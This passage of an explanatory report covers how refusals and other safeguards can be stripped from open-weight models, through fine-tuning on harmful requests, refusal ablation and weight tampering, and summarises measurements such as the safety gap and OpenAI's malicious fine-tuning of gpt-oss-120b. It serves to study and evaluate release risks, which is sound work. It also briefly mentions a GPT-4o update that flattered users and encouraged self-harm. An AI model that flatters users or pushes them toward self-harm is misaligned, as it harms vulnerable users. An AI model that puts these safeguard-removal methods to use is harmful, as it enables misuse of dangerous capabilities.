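# How easily unsafe capabilities can be recovered from open-weight AI models, and what the measurements show about releasing them

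## Open weights, safeguards and what "easy to recover" can mean

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Developers usually train these models to refuse harmful requests before publishing the weights, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model or edit it directly. The safety of a release therefore depends less on how the model behaves at release than on what other people can turn it into and how much effort that takes. Researchers measure that effort in several ways that do not all capture the same thing, so a model can get a reassuring result on one measure and an alarming result on another.

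The leading open-weight models are close to the best available. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on a common index of capability. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, against 368 for the leading public closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag looks longer in computer security. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.AI as the top open-weight model in that field.

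### Where a model's abilities and refusals come from

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and the largest models have more than a trillion weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's outputs.

Most of the adjusting happens in pretraining, when the developer has the network predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining yields a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not been specifically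 trained to answer people.

Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. Much of it consists of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology images, for instance. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can fine-tune a model, not just its original developer.

Refusal training is post-training that teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers collect requests that they want the model to turn down and fine-tune it on examples of declining. They also have people rate the model's answers and adjust the weights to favour the kinds of answer that earn high ratings (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Most then look for jailbreaks, prompts that get round the refusals, and train the model against those too. This training changes how the model responds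 to certain kinds of request, but it need not remove or alter the knowledge that a compliant answer would have drawn on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that developers find it hard to remove knowledge from a model once it has been learned.

Two other safeguards aim at the knowledge itself. Data filtering removes hazardous material from the training data before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. Unlearning edits a finished model to remove something it has already learned.

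Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft (2021) reduced this in *LoRA* (short for low-rank adaptation) by freezing the original weights and training a small correction that is added to them. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, W. LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A a short, wide one, and trains only B and A. In the language model GPT-3, W can have 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, which is about 151 million numbers. If B has four columns and A has four rows, together they hold about 98,000.

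Fine-tuning GPT-3 by training an adapter, a small add-on to the model, reduced the resulting file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. Using an adapter still requires the original model, which anyone can download if its weights are open.

Adapters this small have limited capacity. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that they matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind on datasets that exceeded their capacity. Most post-training falls in the range where the two perform equally well. Adapters are suited to bringing out an ability that a model nearly has already, but they may not be suited to teaching it a large new body of knowledge.

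### What a developer gives up on release

A company that keeps its model's weights private can check who its customers are, screen their inputs and the model's outputs, keep logs, and close the accounts of people who break its rules. Bengio and colleagues add that it can monitor the model's internal computations and written reasoning for signs of trouble, and shut the system down if it finds any. A developer can do none of this for copies that run on other people's machines. It can include filters with the release, but users can switch them off.

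A developer also cannot recall a model once it has published the weights. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

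Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual misusers. More determined ones can find a copy someone else has stored. The developer can also publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw has reason to keep the old one.

Companies that release weights accept this description. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot undo that decision. It adds that after release, developers can no longer trace a case of misuse back to its source. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released two open-weight models, also treats release as irreversible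 and the risk of misuse as real.

Neither company treats irreversibility as a reason to stop releasing weights. Open weights let outside researchers inspect a model closely, let organisations with sensitive data run it on their own premises, and let people adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. But because a release can't be undone, a developer has to find out whatever it wants to know about modified versions of its model before releasing it.

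### Five questions under one name

A developer that asks how accessible an unwanted capability is in a model it plans to publish could be asking at least five different questions. A harmless example helps to separate them. Suppose a company trains a coding model to decline any request for a program in Fortran, an old language still common in scientific computing. To test the model, the company sets it 200 programming exercises and measures the share for which it produces a working Fortran program. All the figures that follow for this model are invented.

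To test whether the model complies as released, the company asks for the 200 programs in the ordinary way and gets working code for 1% of them. This measures how well the refusals hold up against a user who changes nothing. For some time, most of the public evidence came from tests of this kind. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a set of open-source tools for comparing a model's behaviour with and without its safeguards, was built in response to the finding that leading open-weight developers had published little evidence of rigorous safety testing.

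A model's capability ceiling is the best score that anyone has reached by modifying it. If someone fine-tunes the model on Fortran exercises and its score rises to 88%, and no other modification has scored higher, the ceiling is 88%. A more skilful attempt may later raise it.

Suppose the company's simulated attacker needed 300 examples and an afternoon on one rented chip to reach a score of 80%. Those figures mean little without the target score, because the last few points may take more effort than all the others together. The effort required also depends on the attacker's circumstances. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to fine-tune and run that the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. The result also depends on how much effort the evaluator allows the simulated attacker. If the company had stopped at 20 examples,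 it might have seen a score of 30% and declared the safeguard sound.

A high score after further training does not show that the knowledge was already in the weights, since the person doing the training may have supplied it. Take, for example, a second model whose developer filtered every line of Fortran out of the pretraining data and never trained it to refuse anything. It also scores 1% as released, because it does not know the language. With enough Fortran code to train on, it might reach 85%, nearly as high as the model that had known Fortran all along. It is also not always clear whether the knowledge is in the weights. The filtered model has seen plenty of other programming languages, and Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from training data that a filter has passed as harmless.

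Ease of recovery can be measured by the number of bits someone must add to a model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) measures the ease of a task by the length of a program that performs it with the model's help. The program has to contain whatever the model lacks, such as a prompt, training examples or an adapter. In one experiment on grade-school mathematics, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems unaided, and a program of 4,358 bits brought one of them, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. That is about 545 bytes, or some ninety words of plain English, though the count leaves out standard software libraries.

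For the two Fortran models, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Trained to refuse Fortran | Fortran filtered from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Score as released | 1% | 1% |
| Best score after modification | 88% | 85% |
| Cost of reaching 80% | 300 examples, one afternoon | 200,000 examples, two weeks |
| Knowledge in the weights | Yes | Only what carries over from other languages |
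| Bits to add to reach 80% | Thousands | Tens of millions |

A company that ran only the test in the top row could not tell these models apart, and measuring the ceiling would hardly help. Cost and bits both separate them, and the two measures agree in this example, but they can disagree. A Fortran manual runs to millions of bits, yet anyone can download one for free. Conversely, a very short program may take a long and expensive search to find, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the bits in the finished program, not the work of finding it.

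Claims about real models also differ in whether they concern the capability an attacker can reach or the effort required. Bengio and colleagues relate that OpenAI fine-tuned its gpt-oss models adversarially and reported that they stayed below its high capability thresholds, which is a claim about capability. They also cite evidence that filtering can prevent harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. That is a claim about effort, and a patient attacker might still reach a high level of capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the safeguards on open-weight models as relatively easy to remove, which also concerns effort and leaves open how capable the model is without them.

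### The inference to be tested

Unlike the other approaches, counting bits puts attacks that use prompts, training examples and adapters on one scale, because all of these take up space in a program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues end their paper by suggesting that this measure could be used to judge open-weight releases. For an unsafe task and a chosen level of performance, an evaluator would ask how much information the model holds about the task, meaning how many bits it saves compared with writing the whole program without it. If the amount is low, they propose, releasing the weights does not make the task "easier to solve".

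The quantity is close to the number of bits that someone must add to the refusing model, but it also depends on how hard the task was in the first place. For example, very little needs adding to get a program that prints a fixed greeting in Fortran, so counting only the added bits, the capability is very easy to recover. But the model has saved its user almost nothing, since the program is only a couple of lines long and anybody could have written it without help.

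Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest the idea in a few lines as future work. Their experiments covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but no unsafe tasks. The proposal is still strong, because a developer that could show its model holds little information about a dangerous task would have grounds for saying that publication gives attackers no uplift. Uplift here means a better chance of causing harm or a quicker way to do it. The argument holds only if the bits can be measured and a reduction in bits corresponds to what an attacker actually gains.

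## What a model can do once its safeguards are gone

A model may fail to give a useful answer to a harmful request because it has been trained to refuse, even though its weights contain the knowledge and skill to answer. It may also lack that knowledge or skill, so that any answer it attempted would be wrong. The difference matters to a developer about to publish weights, because attackers can train refusals away but have to supply any missing knowledge or skill.

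An ordinary test can confuse a model that refuses to answer with one that doesn't know the answer, because both score zero. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks from new technology, had this problem in 2026 when it compared a new model with older ones on two biology tests. Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions, yet outscored the new model on the ones they answered. Marking refusals as errors would make both models look weaker than they are. Leaving out the refused questions could also distort the scores, because those questions may have been harder or easier than the rest.

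Evaluators can avoid this problem by testing a version of the model that does not refuse, called a helpful-only model. Anyone can make one from an open-weight model, but for a closed model the developer has to provide it, as OpenAI did for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Removing a model's refusals to make it helpful-only exposes capabilities it already had. An attacker may also be able to increase those capabilities by training the model on the harmful task, connecting it to the web, or letting it try the same problem many times. In 2025, one group of researchers removed the refusals from models of many sizes and compared each model before and after. Another group, at OpenAI, tried to make a single model as dangerous as they could.

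### The safety gap

In *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measure a model's effective dangerous capability, its ability to give accurate and usable answers to harmful requests. The safety gap is how much this capability rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

The direct way to measure it would be to put realistic harmful questions to the model and mark the replies against expert answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports no such test in existence, and publishing one would be a hazard in itself. The toolkit therefore estimates two quantities separately and multiplies them:

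effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are mostly harmless, but people who can answer them are likely to know more dangerous things too. The toolkit records which of the four answer letters the model rates most probable, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused to reply. Compliance is the share of 1,111 openly harmful requests that the model answers rather than refuses, as judged by another AI model.

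Suppose, again with invented figures, that the coding model that declines to write Fortran gets 80% of multiple-choice questions about Fortran right but complies with only 2% of requests for Fortran programs. Its effective capability is 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.016. Removing the refusals leaves accuracy at 80% but raises compliance to 95%, so effective capability rises to 0.76, a gap of 0.744. A smaller model has the same compliance rates before and after but an accuracy of only 50%, so its effective capability rises from 0.01 to 0.475. Its gap is smaller, at 0.465, because it knows less about Fortran.

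The toolkit removes refusals in two ways. The first is to fine-tune the model on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The second, refusal ablation, requires no training and edits the weights to suppress a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals. Both ideas predate the toolkit, and in 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish undid the refusal training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200. The toolkit's contribution was to apply the same measurements before and after removal across two whole families of models, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights.

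The table gives the biology results from *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, with products calculated from the paper's rounded figures. Refusal ablation did not work on the smallest Qwen model or the largest Llama model, so those two rows show results from fine-tuning on harmful requests instead.

| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Compliance, before → after | Effective capability, before → after | Safety gap |
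|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.01 → 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3B | 66% → 66% | 3% → 85% | 0.02 → 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama 8B | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.15 → 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Llama 405B | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 51% → 45% | 74% → 51% | 0.38 → 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.10 |
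| Qwen 7B | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.32 → 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 32B | 81% → 81% | 20% → 100% | 0.16 → 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.18 → 0.82 | 0.65 |

Accuracy barely changes when refusals are removed, except in the smallest Qwen model. Refusal training had changed what the models would answer without removing their knowledge.

Removing refusals tends to raise scores more in larger models because they know more, and once a model complies with nearly everything, its knowledge limits what it can do. Testing the Llama models only as released would not reveal this. The 1B and 405B versions score 0.01 and 0.03 as released, so they look about equally harmless, but they score 0.38 and 0.68 with refusals removed.

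Among the Qwen models, the gap between effective capability before and after safeguards are removed also widens with size because the larger models refuse far more often as released. From the 1.5B model to the 72B model, effective capability after removal rises by 0.22, while effective capability before removal falls by 0.33. More frequent refusals therefore account for more of the widening than greater knowledge does.

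The safety gap also grows less regularly with model size than the general trend suggests. Llama 8B has a larger gap than Llama 3.3 70B, because the released 70B model already answered 18% of the harmful requests. The smallest Qwen model has almost no gap, because it refused very little before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning made it worse at everything. The gap measures how much a test of the released model would miss. A developer deciding whether to publish weights needs the model's score after its safeguards are removed, because a model released without safeguards would have no gap, however dangerous it was.

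People can remove safeguards without meaning to. The toolkit's creators also fine-tuned Llama 8B on 1,000 examples in which every answer was safe and many were explicit refusals. Its compliance with harmful biology requests rose from roughly zero to 86%. A business that adapts an open-weight model for a harmless purpose and publishes the result may therefore release a helpful-only model by accident.

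Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives only a rough estimate. Guessing at random among four answers gives 25% accuracy, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would still score 0.25. Accuracy and compliance are also measured on different questions, and if a model is less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless stand-ins, the product overstates the danger. A multiple-choice test also does not measure the quality of a long answer. Fine-tuning on harmful requests lowered Llama 8B's answer-quality score on harmless trivia questions from 93% to 70%, a loss that does not show up in its WMDP accuracy. Refusal ablation lowered the quality score only to 92%.

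### Malicious fine-tuning: the gpt-oss study

Removing a model's refusals doesn't show how much more a skilled attacker could teach it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this for gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published its weights in August 2025. They trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They left out one risk that OpenAI tracks, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, because they judged that the model was far from a worrying level of that ability.

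The simulated attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data, and computing time worth at least a million dollars. The simulation did not test what attackers with smaller budgets can do.

Most of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and the training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, while the model maintained its performance on a general science test.

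For biology, the researchers continued training the model and let it use a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing considerably raises scores on biological risk tests. The training tasks came from public datasets and collections OpenAI had built with specialists. The researchers also made extra practice material for finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the skill on which the model trailed human experts the most.

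They then ran four main tests. One consists of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by working in a laboratory or by knowing someone who does. Another asks for long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat. ProtocolQA describes a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and asks how to fix it. TroubleshootingBench does much the same with procedures that scientists wrote down from their own work and that nobody can find online. The charts in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* give these scores, in per cent:

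| Model | Tacit knowledge | Long answers | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b as released | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| with refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| with browsing as well | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| with biology training as well | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
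| Qwen 3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

Refusals substantially lowered gpt-oss's score on only one of the four tests, the long written answers. Its score there rose from zero to 62.5% as soon as the refusals were removed, and the final version scored more than three times the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The released model hardly refused at all on the other three tests, so removing refusals brought no real gain. Browsing added about eight points on tacit knowledge, and the biology training added almost nothing beyond that. Limited ability, rather than refusal, kept the model's scores low on the protocol tests. Even after the targeted practice, it scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, where the expert baseline is 54%, and 25.7% on TroubleshootingBench, where the baseline is 36.4%.

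The argument relied heavily on a comparison with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking severe risks, a model reaches the High level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had placed o3 below High, so if a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss was no better than o3, it should also fall below High.

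o3 was ahead on three of the four tests, though only barely on the long answers. The published accounts conflict on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues write that gpt-oss led by a point, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the document that accompanied the release, ranks o3 first. The difference is too small to matter. SecureBio ran four more biology tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. Its wider assessment, summarised in the model card, also included hands-on testing by experts and rated the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

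A model that scores below o3 can still be strong in biology, because o3 outscores experts on several tests. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on a virology test that SecureBio built with the Center for AI Safety, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialties. METR (2025), a research non-profit that reviewed OpenAI's methods, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, all except ProtocolQA, which tests protocol debugging. Whether gpt-oss could reach the threshold therefore depended largely on how well it could be made to debug protocols.

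For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve hidden text. They gave the model a computer terminal with standard security tools and a web browser, and blocked the sites that carried solutions. They trained it on 264 challenges, mostly at high-school and college level, and kept a professional set for the final test.

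The training made little difference. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error and remained three percentage points below o3's. The researchers also tested the models on five simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to chain several steps together, and every model scored zero without hints.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain to the fact that removing refusals and using a browser, which had both helped in biology, could do little here. The released model never refused these exercises. It did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses at carrying out long tasks, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach. Training on cybersecurity exercises did not fix these weaknesses, and gpt-oss had already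 had extensive training in such skills before its release.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviewed the work, concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing model already came close. The researchers fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated what the others could reach and made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. Fine-tuning the other models too would probably have strengthened OpenAI's conclusion. Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for the 2026 ICLR conference describes the net new harm from the release as limited.

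### Why a measured ceiling is a lower bound

The highest test score that evaluators have reached by modifying a model is a lower bound on the highest score that any modification could achieve. If the best result so far is 70%, the model can score at least 70%, and the failure to reach 80% shows only that the people who tried did not succeed with the methods they used. Evaluators cannot tell from their own data how much higher the true maximum might be. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that the machine learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, more generally, that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe.

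A model's measured capability can depend heavily on the method used to remove its safeguards. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Llama 8B had an effective capability of 0.53 in biology after fine-tuning on harmful requests, and 0.73 after refusal ablation. An evaluator who tried only fine-tuning would have reported a maximum more than a quarter too low. The figure for Llama 405B comes from fine-tuning alone, so it may also be too low.

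The number of attempts matters as well. The cybersecurity scores for gpt-oss count a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in twelve tries. To estimate what more tries would bring, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

share solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success on a single attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. Suppose p is 10%. If the attempts are fully independent, α is 1, and ten attempts succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If α is 0.5, ten attempts are equivalent to only √10, or about 3.2, independent ones, and the probability falls to 28%. The curve fitted to the real results reached 75% on the professional challenges at 367 attempts. An attacker searching published code for flaws can make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system probably can't,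 because hundreds of failures would attract attention.

Wallace and colleagues list other ways they may have fallen short. Their training data were small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography exercises but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools around the model were basic, even though earlier research had found that systems do better when they divide a task among several AI agents. They also did no further pretraining, which an attacker might use to restore some of the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of gpt-oss's original training data.

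Wallace and colleagues indirectly tested whether restoring the biology data filtered out of gpt-oss's training would help an attacker. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training had included about twice as much biology-related material. After they removed the refusals from both, the two models scored about the same on biology. The filtering had apparently not weakened gpt-oss much, which suggests that restoring the missing data would not give an attacker a quick gain. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a single comparison between two models that may differ in other ways.

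The result is limited to the kind of attacker the study simulated. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the study assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and publishes the new weights. A malicious user could then start from a more capable model without paying for the improvement.

The published weights of gpt-oss will stay as they were in August 2025, but the methods, data and tools for modifying them will keep improving. An estimate of the model's maximum capability made before release can therefore become too low, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if somebody later exceeds that estimate.

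This attempt is nevertheless worth taking seriously. Wallace and colleagues used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, and few attackers would have anything equivalent. Some of their biology data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. When reinforcement learning improved cybersecurity performance only slightly, they tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful solutions and having it choose the best of several possible next steps. No alternative gained more than four points. In biology, taking the model's most common answer over many attempts did not help either.

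OpenAI also received 22 recommendations on its methods from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, and acted on 11. The changes included more training data on protocol debugging and a new test that the model could not have seen online. The review was narrow, because suggestions had to be feasible within 14 working days and METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published. METR's main remaining complaint is that OpenAI did not share its internal criteria for High biological capability, which OpenAI told METR it had fixed in advance. Outsiders therefore know roughly how capable gpt-oss was, but can't check how close it came to the threshold.

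A lower bound is more reassuring the further it falls below the level that would cause concern. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 26 points below the expert baseline, and the targeted biology training had added fewer than three points. A somewhat better attempt would probably not have closed that gap, although a different kind of attempt might have. The zeros on the simulated networks are harder to interpret because a model that fails at the last step scores the same as one that fails at the first.

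That distance shrinks as models improve. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Wallace and colleagues had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold. If a model were that near the threshold, one failed attempt to push it across would be weak evidence that the next would fail.

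## What recovery costs an attacker

Recovery cost is the effort an attacker needs to reach a given score with a modified model, whether in examples, training steps, computing power, money or skill. The best score anyone has reached does not show how hard it was to reach. Recovery cost affects how many people could misuse a model, since far more people can spend an afternoon and a few dollars than a year and a million dollars. Researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that take a lot of effort to remove, but many of these looked successful only until other people tested them.

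### A curve with a stated attacker

The resources an attacker needs depend on the score they want, so the best way to report them is a curve of score against resources used. For the invented coding model that refuses to write Fortran, the score would rise from 1% with no training examples to 30% with 20 and 80% with 300, and might level off at 88% after 2,000.

The curve also depends on which attacks the evaluator tries and how the evaluator tests the result. Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or internal activations, and a claim about it has to fix all of these things. It can be written as a maximum:

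S(B) = max score(θ_{a,b}, f), over all attacks a in A, budgets b ≤ B and test formats f in F

To simulate an attacker, an evaluator tries a set of attacks A on the released weights θ. Spending b on attack a produces a modified model θ_{a,b}, where b can be at most the attack budget B. The evaluator tests each modified model in a set of formats F, such as multiple choice or free-form answers. S(B) is the highest score on the unsafe task across all these attacks, amounts spent and formats. A model is more tamper-resistant if S(B) stays lower as B grows. The recovery cost of a target score δ is the smallest B for which S(B) is at least δ.

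Suppose 300 examples bring the Fortran model to 80% when it writes whole programs but only 55% when it fills in missing lines, and every other attack within the budget does worse. Then S(300) is 80%, because an attacker can use the model in whichever way works best. Evaluators often also require the modified model to keep most of its general ability, since a model that agrees to every request but can no longer write sensible sentences is of little use.

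In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define the attacker's effort as the fewest training steps that any attack in a given family needs to bring the model's error on the harmful task down to a chosen level. With either definition, adding another attack to the set can make a model look less resistant but never more.

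### Examples, steps, compute and dollars

Changing the unit used to measure an attacker's effort can reverse the ranking of two models. In the invented figures below, an attacker can bring either model to 80% on Fortran. Each training step adjusts the weights once, here using ten examples.

| | Model A | Model B | Easier to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different examples needed | 100 | 1,000 | A |
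| Passes through the examples | 40 | 1 | |
| Training steps | 400 | 100 | B |

Model A would be easier for someone with few Fortran programs and plenty of computing time, and Model B for someone with many programs and a slow computer.

Research on tamper resistance often counts training steps, a poor unit for comparing models because a step can use any number of examples and takes more computation on a larger model. Counting tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, corrects for the number and length of the examples. Counting arithmetic operations also corrects for model size. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) counts operations for prompt attacks. It plots the share of attacks that succeed against the average number of operations per prompt, then reads off the computation needed to reach a chosen success rate. If the attacks never reach that rate within the computation allowed,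 it records the amount needed as infinite, although a higher limit might have been enough.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how many dollars a thrifty attacker would pay to find one reusable prompt that gets past a model's refusals across a whole field of harm. The simulated attacker tries each candidate prompt on a few requests before paying for a full test, so the estimate depends on the attacker's spending strategy as well as on the model.

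None of these units measures the attacker's skill. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) cite the security industry's ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so it specifies the attacker, the tools and the time. A figure of 500 training steps alone leaves out the attacker and the tools.

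The number of training steps can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by two weights gives identical answers whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 20 and 0.3, because both pairs multiply to 6. But training adjusts each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so one small step moves the output about thirty times as far with the second pair.

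Rosati and colleagues made a similar change to two real models, rewriting their weights without altering their behaviour. One of the models had learned from data with hazardous biology filtered out. They then trained the published and rewritten versions of both models on biology questions and counted the steps each version typically took to get 60% of the training questions right. The unfiltered model took 125 steps as published and 225 after the rewrite, while the filtered model took 150 as published and 125 after. The result comes from three runs of each version with one simple training method, but it shows that a difference in steps need not reflect a difference in what two models know.

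### Prompts compared with tampering

Many safety tests change only the prompt. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured how much such tests miss. They used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model for each method. They added one model that other researchers had already published, for a total of 65. They attacked each model with five methods that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or with its internal activations as it runs.

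The table shows the accuracy of the original model and the best version from four of the methods on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing gets 25%. The last column shows the quality of each model's long answers on general topics before any attack, scored out of 1.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
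| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

Representation rerouting lowered accuracy by 44 points. The best prompt attack restored 2 of those points, and the best tampering attack restored 40. Fine-tuning achieved such recoveries within 16 steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

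TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, was the exception. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the model's accuracy by more than ten points. But the defence had damaged the model so badly that it often struggled to write fluent text.

Che and colleagues also found that tampering with a model by fine-tuning it gives a cautious estimate of what unfamiliar prompt attacks might achieve, which makes it useful for testing closed models too. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied more prompt attacks without telling the researchers building the defences how they worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat these on 60 models but underestimated the danger on the other five. Because of these exceptions, and because all 65 models descended from the same original,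 the pattern may not hold everywhere.

Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. Different attacks therefore seem to exploit related weaknesses, and an evaluator can learn something about untried attacks by testing a few varied ones. However, the results of the two attacks that fine-tuned models on biology papers differed from the rest, so developers can't count on prompt tests to predict how well those attacks will work.

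### Scoring a whole attack

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, compress the course of an attack into one number, the tamper resistance integral. They fine-tune a model for 500 steps, test it at the start and after every 100 steps, and combine the results:

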